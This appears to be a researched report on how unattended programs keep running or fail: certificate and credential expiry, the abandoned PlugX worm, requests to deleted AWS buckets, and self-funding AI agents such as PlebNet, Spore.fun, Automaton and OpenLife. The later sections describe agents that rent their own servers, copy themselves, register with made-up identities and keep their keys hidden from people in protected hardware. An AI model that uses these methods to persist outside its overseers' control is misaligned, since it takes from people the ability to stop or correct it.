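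The program also needs to handle shorter certificate lifetimes. According to heise online's *Web PKI*, Let's Encrypt will cut its default lifetime to 64 days on 10 February 2027 and to 45 days on 16 February 2028. The article predicts that most administrators will notice little difference. A program that reads the end date will renew more often. But some owners may have scheduled renewal every 60 days without having the program check that date. From 2027, such a program would renew each certificate only four days before it expired. From 2028, the site would have an expired certificate for 15 days out of every 60.

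An owner may not hear about such a failure. Let's Encrypt used to email people whose certificates were about to expire, but stopped on 4 June 2025, partly because so many of them had reliable automation.

### The end of the first ACME version

A renewal program that has worked for years will stop working if the certificate authority withdraws the version of the ACME protocol that the program uses. Let's Encrypt's *End of Life Plan for ACMEv1* set out the replacement of the first version with the second. Let's Encrypt stopped accepting new accounts through the old version in November 2019 and new domains in July 2020. Renewals for existing sites continued until June 2021.

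Starting in January 2020, Let's Encrypt emailed only those affected owners whose addresses it had. In the message, reproduced in its *Upgrade letsencrypt client*, Let's Encrypt advised people to ask whoever had installed their certificate if they didn't know how it was managed.

Let's Encrypt switched the old version off for short periods, known as brownouts, so that owners who received no emails would notice the errors and investigate. It planned ten brownouts between January and May 2021, starting at 6 hours and ending with a week, for a total of about 24 days.

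A brownout was unlikely to alert anyone to an abandoned site. A program that started renewing 30 days before expiry could fail throughout a week-long brownout and still have about three weeks to try again. Visitors would have seen nothing wrong, and the only trace would have been an error in a log that nobody read.

The final shutdown did not break these sites at once either, because their certificates had not yet expired. A program that renewed certificates 30 days early would have had one with about 30 to 90 days left. Most abandoned sites that still used the old version would therefore have failed in July or August 2021, weeks after the shutdown.

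Just before the cutoff, the old version accounted for 0.6 per cent of the certificates Let's Encrypt issued. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the sites using them had been abandoned. At first, the old programs received an error message that explained what to do. More than 90 days later, once all the old certificates had expired, Let's Encrypt removed the address they contacted. An owner who returned after that would have found only a general connection error.

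Let's Encrypt has since withdrawn a narrower service in a similar way. The service issued certificates that a program can use to prove its identity to a server. According to Let's Encrypt (2026), it was due to end on 8 July 2026, and in the last weeks only accounts that had already requested these certificates could get more.

### Logins that lapse and keys that do not

Most credentials that programs use to log in are not certificates. Some are tokens that expire if the program stops using them. Suppose a service cancels any login unused for 90 days. The emoji bot posts every three hours, so it would never reach the limit, even if nobody was watching it. But a script that files a report once a year would lose its login between runs.

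Such a rule could also turn a temporary failure into a permanent one. If an unpaid bill kept the bot's host offline for four months, the bot would have no valid login when the host came back, and somebody would have to log in again by hand. No published figures seem to exist on how many unattended programs stop this way.

Unlike a certificate, an API key or a cloud access key need not have an end date. It is a long string of characters that the provider usually accepts until somebody revokes it. Datadog (2025), a company that sells monitoring and security tools for cloud systems, found an access key more than a year old on 59 per cent of AWS's IAM users, which are login identities for people or programs. The share was 55 per cent for the equivalent accounts on Google Cloud and 40 per cent for applications registered with Entra ID, Microsoft's login service.

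Many of these keys have no apparent use. In an older edition of Datadog's *State of Cloud Security*, 60 per cent of IAM users had an active key more than a year old, and more than half of those users had credentials unused for over 90 days. A rule cancelling credentials after 90 days without use would therefore have affected at least 30 per cent of all IAM users. In another edition, the share of users with keys more than three years old had risen steadily on both AWS and Google Cloud.

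### How many leaked keys still work

Programmers sometimes accidentally publish a key in code they upload to GitHub. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding such leaks, checks whether leaked keys and passwords still work, and later retests the working ones. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) gives the January 2026 retest results for 2022, and the report's web summary adds the later years.

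| Year of leak | Share still valid |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

Most of the losses seem to come early. Almost a quarter of the 2025 group had stopped working by the following January, while the older groups differ by only a few points. The groups may not be alike, but GitGuardian also tested the 2022 group twice. Nearly 70 per cent of those keys were still valid in January 2025 and just over 64 per cent a year later. This implies that about 8 per cent of the keys still valid after more than two years stopped working over the next year.

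These percentages cover only keys that GitGuardian had confirmed were working. The report also states the figure as 64 per cent of all secrets leaked in 2022, which its method does not support. In its other samples, only 12 per cent of the secrets on exposed GitLab servers (which store code) were valid, as were about 11 per cent of those that an attack had collected from nearly 7,000 computers. Some secrets in these samples may never have worked, so these two figures can't be used to calculate a hazard rate.

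Both companies sell products that address the problem they measure, and their figures come from their own data. GitGuardian can test only keys for services it knows how to check. Its results may not apply to keys that never leaked, because owners have less reason to revoke those.

GitGuardian suggests that old keys survive because replacing them is risky. Several programs may contain the same key, and a team that revokes it may break something it had forgotten about. Companies have the same reason to leave unidentified servers running. This caution can keep an abandoned program running, but it can also leave the program's key usable by a thief who finds it.

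Unlike access keys with no expiry date, certificates expire even if nobody acts. In a joint study with Google, GitGuardian examined a million leaked private keys and matched about 45,000 of them (4.5 per cent) to certificates that browsers would trust. About half of the matched keys belonged to a certificate that was still valid when the key leaked. By September 2025, only 2,600 of the certificates were valid. Few owners contributed to this decline, since fewer than 10 per cent of the organisations that GitGuardian warned about their leaked keys replied. The certificate authorities eventually revoked the remaining certificates.

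A key with no end date would help the first section's imaginary bot only modestly. If the credential risk fell from the invented 20 per cent a year to the 8 per cent implied by GitGuardian's data on older keys, the bot's chance of surviving the year would rise from 41 to 48 per cent.

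## Programs that outlived their owners: the PlugX worm and the clients of deleted storage

Some programs keep running for years after a server or storage area they depend on is gone. They are hard to count, but anyone who takes over its address can see which machines still contact it. Security researchers have done this with the abandoned address that the PlugX worm contacted for commands and with about 150 deleted storage areas on AWS.

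### A worm whose operators had left

PlugX is malware that gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. Groups linked to China have used it since at least 2008. In 2020, one of these groups, Mustang Panda, released a version that copies itself onto USB drives and from there onto other computers. That version is a worm, a program that spreads without further help from its makers.

Each infected computer contacts a command address for instructions. All copies of this version used the same address, which the operators stopped using at an unknown date. SecurityWeek reports that they probably left because the worm had infected more computers than they could manage.

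In September 2023, the French security company Sekoia acquired the address for $7. *Unplugging PlugX*, a conference talk by two of its researchers (Aimé and Meslay, 2024), reports that Sekoia's server was soon receiving about 1,000 requests a second. Between 90,000 and 100,000 internet addresses contacted the server every day, and about 2.5 million did so over six months. Sekoia had expected a few thousand victims, according to The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries*.

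The worm could survive without its command address because it did not need instructions to spread. Copies started up with the computer, requested commands, received none and kept infecting USB drives, although they were of little use to the spies who had released them.

### Why addresses are not machines

The worm sends nothing that identifies a particular computer, so Sekoia could count only internet addresses. Dozens of computers in an office may share one address, which lowers the count. Many internet providers change their customers' addresses from time to time, so one computer can be counted more than once.

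Changing addresses distort long counts the most. If 95,000 infected computers each got a new address once a week, they would use about 2.47 million addresses over 26 weeks, almost exactly Sekoia's total, with no new infections. The weekly interval is invented, but the example suggests that the daily count is the better guide to the worm's size. Aimé and Meslay called it "essentially a small botnet", meaning a group of infected computers under common control. Yet Sekoia later told The Hacker News (2024) that PlugX had affected several million victims.

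SecurityWeek also reports 20,000 new infections a day. If each infection added an address, this can't be an average for the whole period, because six months at that rate would produce about 3.6 million addresses. Sekoia couldn't reliably tell a new infection from an old computer with a new address.

The count may omit some copies, because the worm's few variants have four known command addresses and Aimé and Meslay did not know what had happened to three of them. Sekoia also did not know how many copies had already disappeared by 2023, so its data cannot provide a hazard rate.

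### Removing the worm

The worm's makers had included a self-delete instruction, so whoever held the command address could remove the worm from any computer that made contact. Sekoia worried about the legality of changing strangers' computers, so it left the decision to the authorities in each country. The French operation began on 18 July 2024, ten months after Sekoia acquired the address.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for records of the infected addresses, 22 were interested in removing the worm and ten went ahead. Sekoia's server sent 59,475 removal messages to 5,539 addresses, about 11 per address, possibly because several computers shared an address or USB drives reinfected computers after the clean-up. Sekoia said the number of addresses was small because the most infected countries had not requested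 removal and some others had included only certain networks.

In the United States, the FBI removed the worm from about 4,258 computers and networks under nine court warrants, the last of which expired on 3 January 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* describes the owners of infected computers as "typically unaware" of the infection.

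Even if the two figures do not overlap, they total only about a tenth of the addresses that had contacted Sekoia on a typical day. Senki's *PlugX Infections* puts the number of infected devices at about 9,000, far below Sekoia's daily count. It draws on work by the Shadowserver Foundation, which alerts network owners to infected machines. The page is undated, but it quotes the French authorities' press release on the operation, so it probably dates from July 2024 or later.

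Senki and Sekoia may have used different methods, but if their counts are comparable, about nine-tenths of the active copies had disappeared, mostly without official help. Owners may have replaced their computers, or antivirus software may have found the worm.

Aimé and Meslay considered the worm "nearly unstoppable" because of the way it spreads. A removal message cannot reach a computer that is never online or a USB drive lying in a drawer.

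Copies of an older USB worm, Retadup, survived in the same places. French authorities took over its command servers in 2019 and removed it from more than 850,000 computers, according to CNews' *Побежденный семь лет назад червь Retadup снова заражает устройства в России* (2026). In 2024, someone re-registered the old command domains and began using the remaining copies to install other malware. It is unclear whether this was the original author, according to The Hacker News' *Retadup Worm Resurfaces 7 Years After Takedown to Spread CoffeeLoader Malware* (2026).

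The security company Kaspersky blocked about 15,000 Retadup attacks between January and September 2026. That figure covers only computers running Kaspersky's software, so it isn't a count of the surviving copies. After about five years without an operator, these copies were again under someone's control.

### Requests to deleted storage

AWS customers store files in "buckets", and traditionally no two customers could have buckets with the same name. The name forms part of a web address, which other people's programs can use to download files. According to AWS, a deleted bucket's name becomes available again, and another customer can claim it. Any program that still uses the old address will then send its requests to the new owner's bucket.

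The security company watchTowr began looking for such names in November 2024 and published its results in February 2025, in *8 Million Requests Later, We Made The SolarWinds Supply Chain Attack Look Amateur*. For a little over $400, including logging, watchTowr registered about 150 names that governments, large companies and open-source projects had once used. The buckets received more than 8 million requests in two months.

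For each request, watchTowr recorded the sender's internet address and the name of the requested file, but it did not supply any files. In The Record's *Researchers warn of risks tied to abandoned cloud storage buckets*, watchTowr's chief executive, Benjamin Harris, compared the experience to buying a house and receiving the previous owners' post.

The number of requests is a poor measure of the number of programs. A program that retries a failed download every minute makes 86,400 requests in 60 days, so fewer than a hundred such programs could have made all 8 million. There were many more, since requests for updates to GitUp, a Mac application for managing code, came from tens of thousands of addresses. But watchTowr had picked names that looked interesting and had once belonged to organisations with many users, so the average deleted bucket probably receives far fewer requests.

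### Separating machines from people

A request usually includes the name of the program that sent it, which helps to show whether a person was involved. The last column of the table is an interpretation, because watchTowr could not see who or what sent each request.

| Sender | File requested | Was a person involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Linux update tools (apt and yum) | Lists of updates for an antivirus product | Often not, since these tools can run on a timer |
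| Tools that assemble software | Lists of required components | Perhaps only to start the job |
| Newly created network appliances | Their own configuration | Probably not |
| Sparkle, an updater inside Mac applications | Notices of new versions | Perhaps only to open the application |
| Browsers loading a web page | Code used by the page | Yes, but without choosing the file |
| Browsers downloading an application | The Houseparty installer | Yes |
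| Employees of a network-equipment company | Templates for setting up cloud servers | Yes |
| curl, a general download tool | Software for managing virtual machines | Unclear, because both people and scripts use it |

watchTowr did not publish a total for each type of sender, so the unattended share is unknown. More than a million requests were for lists of software components, which makes at least an eighth of the total probably automatic.

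A program that sends automatic requests may still have someone looking after it. GitUp is popular, and many of its users were presumably at their computers when it checked for updates. A server that builds a company's software may belong to an attentive team that has overlooked one old address.

The signs of neglect are clearer in the case of Houseparty, a social network that closed in 2021. About three years later, copies of its Mac application were still checking for updates, even though they no longer had a network to connect to. Requests for Houseparty files came from almost 3,000 addresses, although some were from people downloading the installer with a browser.

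The antivirus product had also moved its updates to a new address, but existing installations kept contacting the old one. One request came from a machine set up for Ubuntu 16, a version of Linux released in 2016. This suggests nobody had upgraded the machine for years, though it may still have been doing useful work.

Another bucket once held downloads for emscripten, a programming tool. The project removed the bucket from its documentation in March 2015, but requests were still arriving more than nine years later. Some may have come from people following old links. It is unclear when the owner deleted the bucket.

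### Failures that nobody notices

Before watchTowr registered the names, AWS answered requests to these buckets with an error because the buckets no longer existed. Many programs can carry on after such an error. If an updater finds no update, the installed version keeps running, and its user may assume it is the latest. A tool that builds software may find the missing component elsewhere.

The error should be more serious for a network appliance that cannot download its configuration. watchTowr saw large numbers of requests for such configurations, apparently from appliances that a cloud system had created automatically to handle extra traffic. It asked the manufacturer how this had happened but got no explanation.

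Unnoticed failures can be even more numerous. *How an empty S3 bucket can make your AWS bill explode* (Willison, 2024) describes how Maciej Pocwierz created a bucket and accidentally gave it a name that a widely used program contained as a placeholder. In one day, the bucket received 100 million upload requests, about twelve times as many as watchTowr's 150 buckets received in two months. Many copies of the program had presumably been trying to upload files to a bucket that their operators had never set up. AWS charged Pocwierz $5 per million requests, including those it rejected, but later refunded him.

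If a program keeps running after a dependency disappears, whoever replaces the dependency may also be able to control the program. AWS blocked most of the bucket names watchTowr had registered so that nobody could register them again. In March 2026 it introduced bucket names reserved for a single customer's account, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 introduces account regional namespaces for general purpose buckets* (2026). Customers have to choose this option when they create a bucket, so it does not protect programs that still use the names of buckets deleted earlier.

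### What an ownerless program needs to persist

PlugX and many of the programs in watchTowr's logs ran on machines that somebody was already paying for to do something else. A family pays to power an infected laptop because it uses the laptop, and a company keeps a server online because its customers need it. A program on such a machine is better protected than one on a comatose server, since an audit that removes idle machines would leave a busy one running.

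These programs also needed no account with the service they contacted. A copy of PlugX has no password that its operators must renew, and anyone can request a file from a public bucket. If unpaid bills, expired credentials and a withdrawn API could not stop the imaginary bot from the first section, its hazard rate would be only 19 per cent a year, and more than half of such bots would still be running after three years. Once the API was withdrawn, however, they would run without posting anything.

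Whether a program can keep running without its API depends on how it handles errors. A script that exits after its first failed request will stop even if its computer runs for another ten years. Copies of PlugX kept contacting an address that did not respond, and Houseparty kept looking for updates. An alert would have made these failures easier to notice, but it might also have led someone to remove the program.

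Even a program that meets all these conditions eventually loses its machine. PlugX can replace lost computers by infecting others, without paying for them as programs that earn money to rent servers for their copies must. If 20 per cent of 100,000 infected computers disappeared each year, the worm would need 20,000 new infections a year, or about 55 a day, to maintain its numbers. SecurityWeek's figure of 20,000 a day would be enough even if only one in 300 were genuine new infections.

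Most of the programs that contacted watchTowr's buckets cannot spread themselves as PlugX does, but new installations can still contain the old address. A cloud service may create appliances from an outdated template, and people may install software by following old instructions. Each new copy then sends requests to the deleted bucket, so the requests can continue after every original machine is gone.

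A program that copies itself may still not last. If Senki's count of about 9,000 devices is comparable with Sekoia's, PlugX was losing computers faster than it was infecting new ones.

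## Software that pays for its own servers: PlebNet, Spore.fun and Automaton

PlugX keeps running on computers that other people pay for. A program could instead earn money to rent its own server, so that it wouldn't depend on an operator's card staying valid. Developers have tried this at least three times since 2016. PlebNet was meant to earn bitcoins by relaying internet traffic, Spore.fun's AI agents sold cryptocurrency tokens they had issued, and an Automaton agent has to find its own source of income. All three rely on cryptocurrency because a program can hold and spend it without a bank account.

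### How PlebNet was meant to earn its rent

Tribler, a file-sharing program from Delft University of Technology, hides who is downloading a file. It fetches files from the ordinary BitTorrent network through exit nodes, servers that make the request on a user's behalf. An exit node looks like the downloader to outsiders, so copyright complaints go to the company that hosts it. Tribler kept its exit nodes in one cluster at one hosting company, so that company could in theory have shut them all down.

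Tribler asked three bachelor's students, Bakker, v.d. Berg and Boodt, for exit nodes that would run on scattered servers and pay for themselves. They built the system, TENNET, between April and June 2016 and described it in *Autonomous Self-replicating Code* (2016). Tribler developed the idea further as PlebNet, later renamed Dollynator.

The program was supposed to earn its rent in three steps:

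1. It uploads data for Tribler's users, and a shared ledger records how much.
2. It sells this upload credit for bitcoins on a market that has no central operator.
3. Before the lease on its server runs out, it rents another server and installs itself there. Any surplus pays for additional copies.

The second step was doubtful because few people had a reason to buy upload credit. Bakker and colleagues acknowledged that the credit had no proven value and that an automatic buyer would have to create demand for it. Tribler's *Dollynator*, the introductory page of the later project's code repository, still describes a "buybot" that spends bitcoins on credit when the market has too few buyers. Whoever funded the buybot would have been indirectly paying for the servers.

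Under the later version's standard selling strategy, the bot waits until one day before its lease ends, then offers all its credit for the price of the next server. If nobody buys within that day, the bot can lose its server even though it has earned enough credit.

### Buying a server through a web form

The students found no hosting company that both accepted bitcoins and let programs place orders through an API. TENNET had to operate an ordinary web browser instead. At a company called Zappiehost, a purchase worked like this:

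1. The program opened the price list in Firefox and pressed the order button.
2. It filled in the registration form with a made-up name and address and chose to pay in bitcoins.
3. It read the amount and the payment address from the next page and paid from its own wallet.
4. After 30 seconds it logged in and looked up the new server's internet address.
5. It told the control panel to reinstall the server, because this let it set a password without having to read one from an email.
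6. It logged in to the server, downloaded its own code from GitHub and ran the installation.

The students wrote separate purchasing code for each of five companies. One of them, Sharkservers, banned the program for fraud because the country it had picked at random did not match its internet address. The students then made the program look up its own location. Another company, Yourserver, sent passwords only by email, so they added a disposable email service. Each fix made the program depend on one more outside service.

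At least one of the five companies changed its website during the 67-day project and broke the code for buying from it. If all five purchase forms had been in use throughout, one break would correspond to about 1.1 breaks per form per year, or a 66 per cent chance that a given form breaks within a year. If the forms broke independently, a program that could use any of the five but never repair its code would have a 13 per cent chance of losing all of them within one year and 55 per cent within two. These estimates are very rough because they rest on a single break, and the real rate may have been higher because the students added two of the companies only halfway through.

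PlebNet later used a separate program called Cloudomate to do the buying. Tribler's page doesn't describe a way for a bot to repair Cloudomate if a purchase stops working.

### The trials of 2016

Bakker and colleagues planned three live trials of increasing difficulty. In the first, a computer with money already in its wallet would buy a server and install the program there. These tests left the students with several rented servers, which they used as exit nodes.

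The hosts treated these exit nodes very differently, in ways their advertised limits would not have predicted. THCServers shut one down for copyright infringement in less than a day, after it had uploaded about 150 gigabytes. An exit node at Zappiehost was still running after using six times its bandwidth allowance. It was uploading about 150 gigabytes a day, roughly a sixtieth of all traffic on Tribler's exit network.

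In the second trial, each new server was supposed to buy the next one with money from its predecessor. The money for the trial arrived late, and then one host changed its website. Tribler did not want to provide more funds until the students had fixed the problem, and by then they had no time left for a large test. The third trial was meant to add real income, but another student group was still building the market for upload credit. So the full cycle of earning money, buying a server and moving to it never ran during the project, although the students had tested its parts separately.

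Tribler was changing as well. Towards the end, the students learned that a redesign would remove every method they knew of controlling it from another program, so they switched to a version of the code that had not yet adopted the redesign. Within ten weeks, changes to two dependencies had required human repairs.

It is unclear how long any later PlebNet bot ran or when its maintenance ended. Tribler's page has no record of runs and no end date.

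### Switching hosts instead of repairing the code

TENNET's one defence against a broken order form was to buy from another company. It chose among five companies at random, each starting with a 20 per cent chance. After a successful purchase, it added five percentage points to the chosen company's chance, then scaled all five so that they again totalled 100 per cent. A first purchase from Zappiehost would raise that company's chance to 23.8 per cent and lower each of the others to 19.0 per cent.

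A company whose form had broken could no longer gain in this way, so each purchase elsewhere would divide its share by 1.05. The students wanted the share of a failed company to approach zero fairly quickly. But after 15 purchases elsewhere, which would take 15 months at one purchase a month, the program would still try the broken form almost 10 per cent of the time.

The later version learns faster because bots share their experience. Each bot keeps a table of scores for the available servers, raises a score after a successful purchase and lowers it after a failed one. It then combines its table with those of other bots, giving its own experience a weight of at least 20 per cent. This can steer bots away from a host that has changed its website, but it doesn't help if every host's purchase form has broken or if the bitcoin wallet used for all purchases fails.

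People could also repair PlebNet. Each new server downloaded the latest code from GitHub, so a maintainer could correct a form once for all future copies. But a bot whose own buying code was broken couldn't buy a new server to receive the correction, so someone would have to update the code on the old server before its lease ended.

### How Spore.fun's agents raised money

With Spore.fun, launched on 25 December 2024, the Phala Network team tried to avoid the problem of finding customers. For *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) interviewed two Spore.fun developers, traced transactions and collected 17,214 posts that the original agent published between January and April 2025.

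A language model generated each agent's posts and decisions. Each agent ran in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that hides a program's data even from the machine's owner. The agent could therefore keep its X password and wallet key where no person could read them.

When an agent started, it issued its own token on Pump.fun, a site for creating and trading such tokens, and advertised it on X. Early sales funded the agent's treasury, which it used to pay Phala for the protected hardware. Buyers were mostly speculating on the token's price, not paying for anything the agent did. Spore.fun agents therefore depended on many buyers who could lose interest at any time, instead of one operator with a payment card.

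The original agent published about 143 posts a day to keep them interested, and about 95 per cent of those posts were replies to other accounts.

In Spore.fun, an agent could create new agents if its tokens reached a total value of $500,000. If they did not reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent's code made it delete itself and send its remaining money to a common fund. Because this rule selected for popularity, an agent could shut down while it still had enough money for its server, which makes Spore.fun a poor test of how long an agent can pay its bills.

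### Only the original agent was left

Thirteen agents descended from the original over four further generations. On 18 May 2025, 144 days after the launch, only the original was still running. Hu and Rong describe attacks by other traders and a general fall in demand for such tokens, but they do not give a cause for each of the 13 closures.

The attackers were "snipers", people or bots that watched the wallets used to fund new agents. As soon as an agent issued a token, they bought the first tokens, which left ordinary buyers with nothing and the new agent without a working market. Spore.fun's developers responded with a patch that spread the money across seven possible launches and kept the one with the least sniping. Ordinary buyers complained that this was unfair. A second patch made the agent start several launches in turn, abandon any that looked suspicious and announce a token only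 once the early buying looked normal.

Spore.fun's developers, not its agents, wrote these defences. Hu and Rong judge that the patches were crucial to the later generations' survival, so Spore.fun still needed people to maintain it, though not to pay its bills.

The developers also tried two funding policies. Descendants of an agent called Adam were to launch their tokens without protection against snipers, in the hope of a few spectacular successes. Descendants of another agent, Eve, were to set aside fixed parts of their treasury for running costs and for keeping their tokens tradable. By May 2025 both lines had died out, but with so few agents and a falling market, this is weak evidence about which policy was better.

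The original agent was rich by comparison. Its wallet held $114,072, and its tokens had a total market value of $1.1 million. If it could convert the whole wallet to cash and spent a hypothetical $1,000 a month on its server and language model, the money would last nine and a half years. None of the retired commercial models in the earlier table was available for more than three years, so an agent with this much money would probably need someone to replace its model long before it needed more money.

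### Automaton's four balance tiers

Automaton is an open-source agent that Sigil Wen's company, Conway Research, released in February 2026. Other projects had already given agents wallets and ways to pay. According to Bankless, Conway's contribution was to combine these parts so that an agent must earn enough to keep running.

Conway Research's *Automaton*, the project's introductory page as of late February, describes a program that creates a wallet when it first starts, uses it to get a key for Conway's services and begins following its creator's initial instructions. The program then repeatedly sends a description of its situation, including its balance, to a language model, which chooses its next action. A separate timer checks the balance and the program's health even while the agent is inactive.

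The balance determines which of four tiers the agent is in:

| Tier | Language model | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | One of the most capable | Frequent timed checks |
| Low compute | A cheaper one | Slower checks, no inessential tasks |
| Critical | As little use as possible | The agent looks for any source of income |
| Dead | None | The program stops |

The lower tiers can keep an agent running much longer. Suppose an agent has $30 and spends $10 a day, mostly on inference. It would stop after three days. If it switched to a model that cut its costs to $1 a day once it had $10 left, it would last twelve days. However, the cheaper model might be worse at finding work, which would make it harder for the agent to earn money in the extra time.

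An Automaton stops as soon as its balance runs out, whereas the hosting companies described earlier usually send warnings for days or weeks. Its creator can prevent this by running a command that adds funds, $5 in the example on Conway Research's page. An agent that receives such top-ups still has a human paying for it, and an outside observer may not be able to tell its income from its creator's deposits.

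### Paying for each request with x402

Automaton can make payments through x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for a single request without opening an account. The name comes from 402, a web error code that means "Payment Required" and that websites had hardly used. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, describe the steps:

1. The agent asks a server for something, such as a piece of data.
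2. The server replies with code 402 and its price.
3. The agent signs a permission to transfer that amount, usually in USDC, a cryptocurrency whose value follows the US dollar.
4. A company called a facilitator submits the permission to a blockchain, a public ledger of transactions, and pays the ledger's fee.
5. The server sees the payment and delivers the data.

This makes very small purchases possible. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Web4 Agent Economy* that the average x402 payment on Base, one of the main blockchains for the protocol, was 5.5 cents. The standard US card-processing fee they cite, 30 cents plus 2.9 per cent, would have been more than five times that amount.

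An agent that pays this way has no card that can expire, but it depends on a facilitator. The largest facilitator handled 63.5 per cent of the x402 payments that Ling and colleagues recorded on Base, so its closure could interrupt many agents at once.

Faults in a seller's own code can also cost it money. Jin and colleagues found developer reports of programs that delivered their work even though the payment failed or was never completed. An unattended agent with this fault could have plenty of customers and still run out of funds.

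### How many Automatons run, and what they could earn

Wen said in February 2026 that thousands of agents were already running on their own, according to *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with him. He also said agents were using up $1,000 of server credit within minutes as they competed to earn money. Even if accurate, neither claim shows whether the agents earned any. There seems to be no independent count of running Automatons.

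Public registers give only a loose upper limit on the number of Automatons. Each one is supposed to register an identity on Base under a standard for AI agents. Jin and colleagues counted 40,591 such identities, from all makers, on Base in August 2026. That total could include thousands of Automatons, but this is unconfirmed, and a registration does not show that the agent is still running.

Jin and colleagues also checked 184 wallets on Base linked to agents that advertised a service to other programs. Of these wallets, 157 had sent at least one successful transaction between January and the start of August. But a wallet that sent a single transaction in January would count as active, so the result doesn't show how many agents were still running in August.

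Figures on x402 income suggest that few sellers could have paid for a server from it. Ling and colleagues examined 136.7 million payments on Base over 280 days to June 2026, worth $44.1 million. They traced where each payer's money came from and where it went afterwards, and sorted the payments into three groups:

| Where the money went | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the payer, or around a closed group of wallets | 21.2% | 54.1% |
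| To a wallet linked to the payer's | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| To a recipient with no known link to the payer | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Some payments between linked wallets could be real purchases, because a company that manages wallets for many customers can look like one owner with many wallets. For the same reason, the third group could include hidden links.

The researchers then looked at a catalogue in which sellers advertise services to agents. Its listings on Base led to only 811 different recipients. Of these, 624 had ever received a payment, with a median total of $3.96, and 249 had received at least $10 in total.

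Many of the advertised services also did not seem to work. Of the catalogue's 910 web hosts on Base, 88 per cent responded in some way, but only 52 per cent returned the payment request they should have. As with the scientific web tools, a server may still respond when it no longer offers its service. The researchers sent each host only one simple request, so they may have missed some working services.

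Ling and colleagues could trace only $187,861 from apparently unrelated payers to services in the catalogue. They put the upper limit for real trade at $20.3 million, because many recipients could be genuine businesses that don't advertise there. The lower figure is about $20,400 a month. At $5 each, Conway Research's example price for a cheap server, that would rent about 4,000 servers but leave nothing to pay for a language model.

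In the 30 days to early August, Jin and colleagues counted 84,314 sellers on Base, who received an average of $7.58 each. If 29.1 per cent of that again came from payers with no known link to the seller, each seller received an average of about $2.20 from such payers. These averages cover all kinds of sellers, not just AI agents, and an Automaton can also try to earn money in other ways, such as betting on prediction markets.

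### Who could still stop them

Developers were repairing or expanding all three systems during the periods described, so none is a clean test of abandoned automation. The systems differ in who funded them and who could cut off that funding.

| | PlebNet | Spore.fun | Automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Sale of upload credit, if necessary to a buybot | Speculators who bought tokens | Customers or trading, plus the creator's deposits |
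| What it paid for | Rented servers | Protected hardware | Servers and language models |
| Who could stop it | Hosting companies | Developers, Phala, X | Conway Research, sometimes the creator |
| Longest documented run | No full cycle in 2016 | At least 144 days | Unknown |
| Known reasons for stopping | Copyright complaint, changed order form | Failed token launches, falling demand | Empty balance, by design |

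PlebNet's developers had little direct control over a running bot. They could use a chat channel to ask it for information such as its balance, but the chat commands could not change what it did. The hosting companies had much more control, and one of them, THCServers, shut down a test server within a day. Spreading the bots over several companies limited how many any one company could stop.

Spore.fun's developers kept a kill switch that could end any agent, although the protected hardware prevented them from reading the agents' keys. X could also cut an agent off from its buyers. X requires a verified phone number for any account that uses its developer API, and in April 2025 it introduced a policy against inauthentic accounts. Its limit of 2,400 posts a day was less of a threat, since the original agent averaged about 143.

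According to Automaton's page, no human operator is required, but the agents run on Conway Cloud, for which Wen was buying physical servers himself. They can also get their language models through Conway. An agent with plenty of money would still stop if the company closed before the agent moved elsewhere. It is unclear how many agents, if any, still run there. A creator can also start the program on their own computer, but then the creator pays for the machine and can switch it off.

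## OpenLife: what AI agents earned against what they cost

OpenLife, an experiment with AI agents in Japan, shows more clearly than Automaton who paid for what, because its researchers published how they funded it. One of the agents, sami, also wrote a public blog about its income and costs.

### Six agents and the people around them

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents that ran on the open internet without an assigned task. The researchers work on artificial life, a field that builds systems with some properties of living things, and wanted to find out whether an agent could keep itself going outside a simulation. The paper covers about twelve weeks, until mid-June 2026.

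The six agents ran on four models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran sami and uro, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ran liv and ne, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ran an agent named "me". Nyx used Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model on a local machine. The paper does not explain how the researchers charged for using it.

A language model keeps no memory between sessions, so the software had to rebuild each agent every time it woke:

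1. A timer, called a heartbeat, starts a session. The researchers set the interval at first and later let the agents change it.
2. The software loads text files in which the agent has described who it is and how it should act.
3. The agent reads a summary of what has happened since, such as new messages and changes in its wallet, which background programs have prepared.
4. It looks up older memories in a graph, a network of short statements joined by links such as "caused" or "came before". A language model has judged how strongly each pair is related.
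5. It acts, for instance by writing code, posting on X or sending a message on the chat service Discord, and records what it did for the next session.

The software deducts the cost of every model call from the agent's budget, and the agent stops when the budget is empty. The budget later worked as a daily cap, according to samiopenlife's blog post *What I'm Selling and Why It Costs Five Dollars*. Once the agent, sami, had spent the day's money, it stopped until 7 am Tokyo time.

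People did much of the maintenance. They created accounts for the agents, repaired failures and made changes the agents asked for. A seventh agent, kei, altered the code under human oversight. The researchers monitored the agents and could halt any of them, so none of the six was abandoned.

### What the paper measured

Masumori and colleagues started with a fixed balance of $600 and let the agents run until it was gone. No agent earned enough to keep going. From 9 May the researchers paid a "basic income" of $15 a day instead. In mid-June a stranger paid $5 for a collection of sami's essays, the first income an agent earned outside a task the researchers had set.

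Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* reports that five agents ran out of money and shut down, while sami supported itself with bounties, bids and books. The newsletter warns that its only source is a thread on X. The paper instead reports that the allowance kept the agents running, including sami.

The researchers also classified about 10,500 Discord messages as either reactions or spontaneous. A message counted as a reaction if someone had written to the agent in the previous 15 minutes. Almost all messages were reactions at first, but spontaneous ones later became the majority. The total number of messages fell once the $15 cap applied.

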